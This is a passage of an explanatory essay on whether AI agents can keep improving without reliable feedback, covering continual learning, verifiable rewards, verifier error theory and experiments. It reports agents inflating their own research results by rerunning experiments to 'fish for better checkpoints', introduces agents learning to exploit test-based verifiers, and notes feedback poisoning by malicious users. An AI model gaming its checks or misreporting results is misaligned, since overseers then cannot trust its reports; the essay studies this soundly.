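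A third objection is that larger models learn more from each example, so the gap may close as models grow. Patel's answer relies on a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which predicts a model's error (its "loss") from its number of parameters N and its training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. For an infinitely large model, the second term would be zero, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. With the paper's value of 0.28 for β, the model could train on 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, a saving that hardly matters when the gap is a factor of thousands or millions.

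The calculation is sound, but it concerns models that learn to predict text from scratch. Patel's case about jobs depends instead on how many examples an already trained agent needs to learn one more task. He says that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but that AI does. His evidence is the industry that sells training data, which employs at least hundreds of experts for each skill and earns billions of dollars a year. The amount of data companies buy doesn't show that a smaller amount would have failed, and a controlled experiment would be much better evidence.

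Companies may also be able to afford inefficient learning. Patel agrees that for common tasks a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. A reader commenting on his December essay argued that tens of thousands of copies of an agent could gather experience, decide which skills they lacked and build environments to practice them. As a group, they might learn a new job faster than a person does, even if they needed 1,000 times as much data. The reader conceded that agents could not learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. This inefficiency therefore matters most in work that seldom repeats itself, and its overall importance depends mostly on how much paid work is like that.

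AI might also invent a better way of learning. In December Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers would do so while lacking the learning abilities of a child. By June he was treating the question as open. His December position became harder to defend in autumn 2026, when AI systems that didn't learn as efficiently as people solved math problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The comparison is imperfect, because research on learning methods requires slow experiments, unlike proving a theorem.

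### Whether an agent has to change its weights

The main reply to Patel is that agents already learn quickly from whatever is in their context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. An agent that has read a company's documents and past corrections behaves differently from one that hasn't, even though its weights haven't changed. Amodei says that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and that making the window longer is an engineering problem rather than a research problem. His best evidence is that a coding agent reads a large codebase into its context and starts work, while a new engineer may need six months to understand it. He says that customers seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

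Nathan Lambert, the author of the textbook on human feedback, made a similar argument on his blog Interconnects in 2025. He thinks Patel found his tools disappointing because nobody gives models the relevant records in a usable form. By one model's estimate, everything published on Lambert's blog would come to only 500,000 tokens and fit into an existing model, but Lambert had never tried giving a model all of it.

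Patel told Amodei that programming is a special case because a codebase is a written record of the work, which few jobs leave. His own video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and hardly any of that is written down. Amodei replied that the codebase example proves his point, since everything the agent needed to learn turned out to fit in the context window. Both can be right about programming, but they disagree about how much of other jobs could be written down.

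Memory is another difficulty. In Patel's example, the open model Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes for each token of context, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. If a million tokens covers a week of work, six months of a single job would need about eight terabytes. Patel grants that engineers have several working ways to reduce this, and he doesn't think model design is the main obstacle.

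Patel is more concerned that the learning doesn't last or spread. When a session ends, the agent loses what it worked out unless something carries it over. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes carrying it over through long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel responds by comparing this to learning the saxophone from notes. A student who has never played tries once, fails and writes notes for the next student, who has never played either. He argues that however many students add to the notes, none will play well on the first try.

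The analogy works for skills that are hard to explain in words, which may include the biologist's ability to recognize macrophages. It is less convincing for much office work. An agent that already writes good reports doesn't need to learn a new skill to follow a note saying that the finance director wants the totals first.

Moving the lessons into the weights creates other problems. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a model knew before. Patel adds that a model needs far more examples to learn through weight updates than in context, where it learns quickly but does not retain the lessons. He therefore regards learning on the job and sample efficiency as closely connected problems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but in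 August of that year Patel was still writing about it as a future development.

Silver and Sutton don't take a side. A footnote to their essay counts adapting in context as learning, so agents with frozen weights could enter what they call the "era of experience".

### Permission to learn from customers

Some feedback goes unused because developers have no right to use it. Business contracts often forbid training on a customer's sessions. The knowledge Patel values most, such as how an organization really works and what tends to go wrong there, is knowledge a company would not want in a model its competitors also use. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who consent and to keep their best models from those who refuse. He says some deals for new users of coding products already work like these discounts.

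Separate weights for each customer would protect secrets better, but nobody else would benefit from what the model learned from that customer. They would also be expensive. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when more than 2,400 requests share one set of weights, and a person with a private set might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency.

Updating a model's weights from user feedback also carries risks, even when customers agree to it. Transformer notes that if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it racism. Lambert's *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, in Interconnects, compares a model that learns permanently from its users to TikTok's feed, but with a stronger optimizer and access to far more private conversations. He would prefer memory features, or models that learn on a person's own device.

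In the two-laboratory thought experiment, the laboratory that learns well from complaints would gain little from complaints it isn't allowed to train on.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Patel sketches how this might work by the end of 2027. An agent would work beside a person for a week, and the person would then give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training would add what the agent learned to the base model. Agents would spread step by step from tasks with automatic checks to less and less similar ones, until they improved mainly through use. RLVR still matters in this forecast because it makes agents competent enough to deploy. The weekly rating is also a verifier, though a crude one, because the person may well approve a week of bad work.

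If deployment experience is so valuable, the company with the most users should pull ahead. Patel has changed his emphasis on this. In December he expected competition to stay close, partly because the first thousand consulting agents would learn a great deal and the next thousand would learn less. In August he predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate. He also said he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026. In February 2026, Amodei had a hunch that within one to three years AI would match a video editor with six months' experience.

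The three complaints about wasted feedback lead to different predictions. If companies are discarding feedback they could already use, training on recorded sessions with today's methods should soon bring large gains. If the problem is that feedback is compressed into scores, a method that learns from the wording of users' corrections should do much better than one that learns from scores on the same sessions. If examples are too scarce, both changes will help with tasks that millions of people share but do little to teach agents the habits of one office, until someone finds a method that learns from a handful of cases.

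If an agent with frozen weights became as useful after six months as a colleague who had been there just as long, Patel would be wrong about weights. The broader view could still be right, because the agent would have learned from feedback that nobody could check. If agents trained only on verifiable tasks could do the work most specific to a new workplace well from the first day, that would be strong evidence against the broader view.

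## The view that neither kind of feedback is a lasting limit

Some people accept that many tasks lack verifiers and that agents learn little from being used, but expect progress to continue anyway. They think that skill learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks, or that AI may help invent better ways of learning. Others think the debate focuses too much on what AI can do, because its impact will depend on how quickly people and organizations change.

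### The bet on general skill

Patel doubts that RLVR will be enough, but he describes the bet he thinks the leading laboratories are making. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments, and expect this to teach general problem-solving skills, such as how to keep working on an open-ended task for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. An agent with those skills could learn a new job within one long session, without a verifier for that job or any change to its weights.

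According to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), data companies divide the economy into ever narrower specialties and hire an expert in each. An expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts, for example, would design a simulated workplace with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories already buy thousands of these environments.

If the bet is right, neither laboratory in the thought experiment would gain much, because their agents would already be good at tasks without verifiers and at learning what they needed from a user's remarks.

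As extreme tests, Patel asks whether an agent trained this way could have given better advice than Lyndon Johnson on winning the 1948 Senate race in Texas, or built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. He calls it an open question whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce such an agent. His doubt comes partly from Amodei's remark that models may get worse at long inputs because developers trained them on shorter ones. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel reasons, it is unlikely to carry over from office exercises to building a business. He admits he may be reading too much into this. A model could handle long documents badly for technical reasons that have little to do with its ability to plan.

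Karpathy is blunter about how poorly anyone understands the way AI gains ability at tasks nobody can verify. He writes that this ability has to come from "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed" or from weaker methods such as imitation.

### Toner's two questions

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner says the bet depends on two questions. Where, beyond mathematics and code, can a computer grade answers to hard problems? And how much will improvement in those areas carry over to other tasks?

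Toner argues that rapid progress requires either that computers become able to grade many more kinds of work, that gains from training spill over widely into work they can't grade, or both. If computers can grade more kinds of work, developers can train on that work directly, and a finished model can make many attempts at a user's problem and submit the one with the highest grade. If gains spill over widely, developers can keep training on the areas they already know how to grade, and the rest will improve too. Progress through wider grading would support the verifier view, since someone would have had to supply the missing verifiers. Only wide spillover would show that agents could improve without them.

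A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. A proposed way of synthesizing a chemical either works or fails, but finding out which takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must satisfy certain constraints has no single right answer, yet a program can check many such constraints immediately. Toner thinks the poetry task is much better suited to training than the chemistry task.

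Toner suggested training agents on users' feedback about whether a task succeeded or failed, much like Patel's weekly thumbs up or down. In 2025 Toner thought agents were not yet useful enough for people to give much of this feedback, but coding agents have since become useful enough.

On spillover, Toner points to habits that models seem to have learned mostly from mathematics and code, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or breaking a problem into parts. These habits should help with almost any hard task. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new ability came from spillover. OpenAI said it trained Deep Research, a web research tool, by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. The company may have found a way to grade those tasks automatically on a large scale, or a little training may have been enough because the underlying model had already learned so much from mathematics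 and code. Toner couldn't tell which, and the same uncertainty applies to most products that do well at something new.

Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach a small share of what people want from AI, and that spillover would then let developers train for much of the rest with small, hand-made sets of examples. Each area could still need hundreds or thousands of examples. The approach would largely succeed if one set could cover an area as broad as a personal assistant's work. But if booking flights and scheduling meetings each needed their own set, developers would again have to build a training program for every part of a job, which is what Patel complained about.

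### Todd's argument

The writer Benjamin Todd gives the fullest defense of continued progress in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026). Some people think superintelligence is far off because AI improves only at tasks like mathematics and coding. Todd says they confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Suppose that agents' skill at programming and at legal judgment each rise by ten points a year, and that legal judgment starts 20 points lower. The gap stays at 20 points, but agents reach any given level of legal judgment two years after they reach it in programming. Todd thinks hard-to-check tasks are roughly like this, "just a couple of years behind", though he allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

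The distinction is sound, but Todd's conclusion also requires the lower line to keep rising. A few years of steady progress can't show that it will, because a skill with a lower ceiling can improve just as steadily until it nears that ceiling. There is also some reason to expect a lower ceiling. Toner notes that training a model to predict human writing naturally leads toward human performance, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, went far beyond the best human Go players because it could keep learning by playing against itself.

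One of Todd's examples is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research that compares the scores models and experts give to arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. A model could lose points for noticing a flaw the experts missed, so the benchmark can show models approaching expert judgment but not surpassing it. Todd, however, expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks.

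Todd's benchmarks have the same weakness as Jason Wei's, since researchers favor tests they can grade quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on one such test from OpenAI while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. A test of legal work or research taste may cover only the part of the work that was already checkable. Todd also cites spending on legal AI and sales of AI-written books, which avoid this problem, although sales are an imprecise measure of quality.

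Todd explains the progress by saying that verifiability is a matter of degree. The standard training methods still work where checks are slow or unreliable, but they take longer. If computing power grows quickly, a large handicap could mean only a short delay. In the forecast *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year, to 2.8 times the previous year's level. By a rough calculation, if a hard-to-check task needs eight times as much computing for the same gain, agents will be about two years behind on it, since 2.8 × 2.8 is about 7.8. A thousandfold handicap would put them less than seven years behind.

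But more computing does not fix every problem with feedback. If a model judge scores long answers too highly, a million more of its verdicts will have the same bias. Todd's argument is strongest for tasks where feedback is only expensive or noisy, and much weaker where it is biased or takes years to arrive.

### Whether AI can find a better way to learn

Todd thinks all this could happen much faster if someone discovered a more efficient learning algorithm. He argues that finding one is probably a verifiable task, so AI could do it in as little as a year. This responds directly to people who think agents learn too little from too few examples, because it implies that AI can search for the method agents lack.

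Patel has come to a similar conclusion. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still criticizes current models, and says in a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now thinks that automated research will remove this shortcoming.

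Patel accepts that AI has done best at well-defined problems and has shown little sign of inventing new fields. He thinks this matters a great deal in mathematics, because the purpose of the subject is understanding. But AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains models more cheaply or makes them smarter, and they don't much care whether a theory comes with it. Patel thinks persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighboring fields, would be enormously valuable to them. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has told him that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

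Patel also cites the evaluation organization METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. As invertedpassion notes, Anthropic withheld many of the figures and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding also concerns well-scoped tasks, which nobody doubts AI does well.

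Cindy Wu objected on X that a researcher has to define a metric before improving it. She argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague concepts into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that good algorithms tend to work far beyond the problem that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it proved just as good at predicting text and generating images.

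The video game test is the better reply, since it measures the kind of fast learning that agents lack. Patel also reports a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. This weakens Wu's objection for pretraining, but less so for agent environments, for which data companies still hire specialists in leveraged buyouts.

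Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this part of the argument. They asked agents to match the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, which trains a model on error messages that are not used in ordinary RLVR. Two models that had not been trained on the paper, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a training method without internet access. Sol achieved 35% of the original method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of its results, so finding the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

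The experiment tested few models on a single target, and Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast. But the experiment also supports Wu's view. Although a program could compute the score, both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The researchers had to check everything the agents reported.

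ronbodkin tries to estimate how much this problem matters. His model separates judging whether a gain from a small experiment will survive at full scale, which the next large training run will show, from judging whether the metric reflects anything people value. If AI gets better at both equally fast, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If AI's judgment of metrics improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. A delay of 20 months would fit Todd's claim that hard-to-check skills will not stop progress. However, ronbodkin assumed the slower rate and did not measure it, and the model has judgment improving steadily in either case, which is what a skeptic would dispute.

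### When organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This contradicts Todd, because if hard-to-check tasks were two years behind and improving at the same rate, the gap would stay about the same size.

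Their evidence so far is a test in which experts rejected papers written by agents. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a report from Nature, describes the method. Kapoor's team took the research questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine learning conference and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. One task was to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to detect faults in a type of neural network. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

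The system ran hundreds of experiments, caught its own fabrications and, unlike the agents in Owen and Bye's test, did not cheat. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, judged its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing power unused. Some researchers blamed the software around the model and thought tighter controls would fix part of the problem. Authors may also be harsh when judging someone else's work on their own topic. Most importantly, one round of tests with two papers can show that a gap exists but not whether it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the trend in those scores will be much better evidence.

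Their main thesis is that human and organizational change, more than progress in capability, will set the pace at which AI transforms society. This thesis doesn't depend on the chasm. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find a faster way to test drugs. Narayanan gives software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

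This is a claim about AI's effects more than its capability, so Kapoor and colleagues could be right about hospitals and regulators whichever laboratory won the thought experiment, and even if Todd is right about capability. But Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework he developed with Kapoor holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself.

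The line between effects and capability is also hard to draw. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the essential work in between that is hard to formalize. That work sounds much like the unwritten knowledge that Patel says agents fail to learn. A company may be slow to benefit from agents because its managers won't reorganize, or because the agents can't learn how the company works. If companies still gained little from an agent that learned as readily as a new colleague, the obstacle would lie in the organizations.

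## How much random error in a verifier training can survive

According to one theory, a verifier only has to do better than chance, and its errors slow training without lowering the level an agent eventually reaches. If so, a laboratory can make up for a mediocre verifier by buying more computing power, and verifier accuracy does not limit agents much. The Qwen Team, however, argues that agents can keep improving only if verifiers stay faithful to what users want, which seems to imply that errors are very harmful.

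### Better than chance

Let T be the true-positive rate, the share of right attempts that the verifier passes, and let F be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that it passes. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, right attempts earn T on average and wrong attempts earn F. The difference is:

J = T − F

Statisticians call this number Youden's index, or J. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin flip has a J of 0. A verifier that is more likely to pass a wrong attempt than a right one has a negative J.

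If a share q of the attempts are right, the mean reward in a large group is qT + (1 − q)F. GRPO subtracts this mean, so the average advantage of each kind of attempt is:

- right attempts: T − mean = (1 − q)J
- wrong attempts: F − mean = −qJ

So training favors right attempts on average exactly when J is above zero, no matter how rare right attempts are. With a perfect verifier, the two advantages would be 1 − q and −q, so the verifier's errors multiply both by J.

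Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and only 5% of an agent's attempts are right. Out of 1,000 attempts, 45 of the 50 right ones pass, along with 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 32% of the 140 passing attempts are right. Yet J is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8 and the mean reward is 140/1,000 = 0.14, so right attempts have an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.14 = +0.76 and wrong ones 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04.

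The wrong attempts score below zero on average because most of them fail. A wrong attempt gets +0.86 the one time in ten that it passes and −0.14 the other nine times. This works only if the same mistake usually fails, because a mistake that always passed would get +0.86 every time.

When GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, errors do more harm, because false positives make the rewards vary more. In this example, the gap between right and wrong attempts in a large group falls to about half of what it would be with a perfect verifier.

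### Learning above and below the threshold

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this average into a prediction about a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of their theory, p changes at this rate:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is positive, p falls toward 0 and the model learns. When J is zero, p drifts at random, and when J is negative, p rises toward 1 and the model gets worse. As long as J is positive, errors affect only the speed of learning. By the paper's estimate, a J of 0.5 means about twice as many training steps.

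To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. They took the verdicts of ordinary program tests and flipped some of them at random. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
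| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Lowering J from 0 to −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, which is clear evidence of the threshold. The evidence that errors only slow training is weaker. With a J of 0.3, the model made at most 40% of the gain it made with perfect verdicts. The runs were too short to show whether it would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about that. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget would end up with a worse model.

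The theory also predicts a permanent loss if training penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point, as *Tulu 3* did. The model then stops improving where the penalty balances the push from the rewards, and a lower J weakens that push.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, although the theory predicts that learning will eventually be faster without false negatives. But their formula offers an explanation for early training, when few attempts are right. A verifier with no false positives then gives rewards that vary little, and dividing by a small σ makes the push larger.

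Other experiments find similar tolerance, with exceptions. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

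Two verifiers with the same J can also have different effects. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and inverted some of the test results, either for individual attempts or for whole groups of attempts. Inverting 10% of individual attempts lowered performance by almost four percentage points in two runs, while inverting 10% of groups lowered it by about one. Inverting 20% of groups lowered it by less than one point, although a loss of nearly three is within the margin of error. An inverted group produces exactly the opposite of the correct update, so the correct groups outweigh it, whereas individual errors scramble the ranking within many groups.

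Ordinary verifiers are usually well above the threshold. In figures from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based answer checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.50. If J were all that mattered, using that judge would roughly double the computing required, a delay of about eight months at the growth in computing power that ronbodkin assumes.

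### Correcting for known errors

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can remove the bias from its rewards. Right attempts earn F + J on average and wrong ones earn F, so subtracting F and dividing by J gives averages of 1 and 0:

corrected reward = (reward − F) / J

For the verifier that passes 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, a pass becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a right attempt and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 for a wrong one.

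Dividing every reward by J multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is about 1.6 when J is 0.8, 11 when J is 0.3 and 100 when J is 0.1. The corrected rewards are right on average, but a developer needs many more of them before the average is reliable. Errors in the estimates of T and F also matter more when J is small.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies this idea to GRPO, with error rates estimated from a small set of attempts whose true outcomes are known. But if the error rates are the same everywhere, the correction can do little for GRPO. Subtracting F from every reward also lowers the group mean by F, so the advantages stay the same. Dividing by J makes the advantages larger, which is like raising the learning rate, but this effect disappears if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an earlier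 correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

The correction helps more when error rates differ between kinds of task. Without it, tasks with an accurate verifier will influence training more than tasks with a poor one. Correcting the rewards removes that imbalance but makes the rewards for poorly checked tasks noisier.

### A vision model as the judge

Agents that operate a desktop computer are a natural place to try this, because few desktop programs report whether a task is complete. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux applications. A vision model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had succeeded. They used a third of the tasks to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system and the rest to train the agent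 UI-TARS.

On Linux, the judge passed about 48% of correct attempts and 25% of wrong ones, so J was only about 0.23. With these rates, the correction turns a pass into a reward of about 3.3 and a fail into about −1.1, and the corrected rewards have roughly 20 times the variance of the raw ones.

Sumyk and Kosovan then tested the agents on an established benchmark for each system. They trained separate models for each system, as well as a shared model for all three:

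| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Shared model, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Shared model, corrected verdicts | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Training on raw verdicts helped in every case, and the separate Linux model gained 13.5 points from a judge that did little better than chance. This is good evidence that a weak verifier can help train agents as well as models that answer math questions.

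The evidence for the correction is harder to interpret. It added an average of 5.1 points for the separate models, but within one operating system it only subtracts one constant and divides by another. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this makes no difference in expectation to the kind of training they used, though it can affect stability in practice. The correction has a clearer purpose in the shared model, where error rates differ between systems, but there it added only 1.4 to 2.0 points. The separate models' larger gains may come from bigger training steps or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the paper gives only one success rate for each setup.

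### Gains from random rewards

If a verifier accepts or rejects attempts by coin flip, T equals F and J is zero. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points with such a verifier. However, in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from 49.4%, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

The gain depended on the model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models barely improved with random rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random and other uninformative rewards had much less effect on a 2025 competition whose questions postdate the model's training data, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

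Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did before this training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and those solutions were correct much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code above 90%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

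Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of a word, and this limit, called clipping, favors words that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance. Rad and colleagues treat the effect of clipping as too small to matter in their theory.

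Other researchers question whether such gains show better reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning the model had seen test questions during earlier training. Shao and colleagues themselves say in the 2026 version of their abstract that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

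The result is therefore weak evidence that agents can do without accurate feedback. It is a better reason to distrust noisy-reward experiments that use only Qwen models, including several above. A Qwen model that improves despite a bad verifier may be learning from the few correct verdicts, or it may be improving for unrelated reasons.

### Errors that repeat

Shao and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching wrong answers, and its score rose by 24.1 points. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent one. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data. A model trained on the answers that were really wrong scored 8 to 10 points lower than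 one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

Accidental human errors also did harm. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Five models trained on corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. A correction formula for noisy rewards did not reliably close the gap, even in math experiments where Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

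These errors differ from coin flips because a mistake in an answer key recurs every time the problem is graded. Suppose the key lists 12 for a problem whose correct answer is 14. Every correct attempt fails and every attempt that ends in 12 passes, so J is below zero for that problem even if it is high for the dataset as a whole. More attempts at the problem only reinforce the wrong answer. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's math data were also easy to learn because the model already tended to give them.

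This is the best response to the theory that supporters of the verifier view have. Paying people to correct 600 examples produced gains that more compute on the original examples might never have matched. The result also suggests that developers should spend more on finding recurring mistakes than on removing random errors.

The theory works only if the chance of a verifier error depends solely on whether the attempt is right, and not on the question, how the agent writes its answer or anything else the agent learns to do. Egashira and colleagues call errors that depend on these other factors "systematic".

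Some systematic errors are harmless in the long run. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that failed every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all right answers, but one model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The false negatives delayed learning because the model first had to learn to stop answering in English, but they never rewarded a wrong answer.

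False positives are more dangerous because they can become more common as a model improves. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge with no answer key rejected 68% of wrong attempts from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. With the strong model, the judge would have to pass more than 83% of right attempts to keep J above zero. A developer who measured J only once, before training, would miss this decline. J can fall even faster if the agent learns which wrong attempts will pass.

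## What happens when agents learn to exploit the verifier

Random verifier errors mostly slow training, but errors an agent can exploit become more common because training rewards the behavior that causes them. A verifier that wrongly passes 2% of attempts at the start of training may wrongly pass 30% by the end, even if the verifier stays the same.

Software repair is a good place to study how agents learn to exploit verifiers, because developers train coding agents on huge numbers of repair tasks. They verify the repairs with test suites, which many researchers consider the most reliable kind of reward for such work.

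### How a code change becomes a training task

Programmers keep the code of a project in a repository. When someone reports a problem, another programmer may propose a change that fixes it, called a pull request, often with new tests to confirm the fix. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turns these changes into training tasks automatically:

1. A program splits an accepted change into the fix and the tests.
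2. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and packages it with the software it needs, so that every attempt starts from the same point.
3. It creates a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail.
4. It checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. If they don't, an agent repairs the script.

The coding agent then receives the old code and a description of the problem, and has to write its own fix.

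The fourth step proves only that the tests can distinguish the original fix from no fix. They may still reject a different fix that works just as well, or accept one that only half works, because the original programmers wrote them for one particular change, sometimes after discussions that the description leaves out.

The Qwen Team gives several examples of flawed tasks. One task's entire description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Another description referred the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. A third task asked for a fix to a package that failed to load without an optional component, but its tests checked unrelated physics calculations. In a fourth, the tests expected a message with a typo, so an agent that spelled the message correctly would fail.

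### Tasks that seemed unsolvable

To find such tasks, the team built an AI agent to act as a judge. It explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests to decide whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using F1, a score that falls both when a judge misses cases and when it raises false alarms. When given examples and the original fix, the judge scored about 91% on clarity but only 81% on whether the tests matched. Judging the match is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests check.

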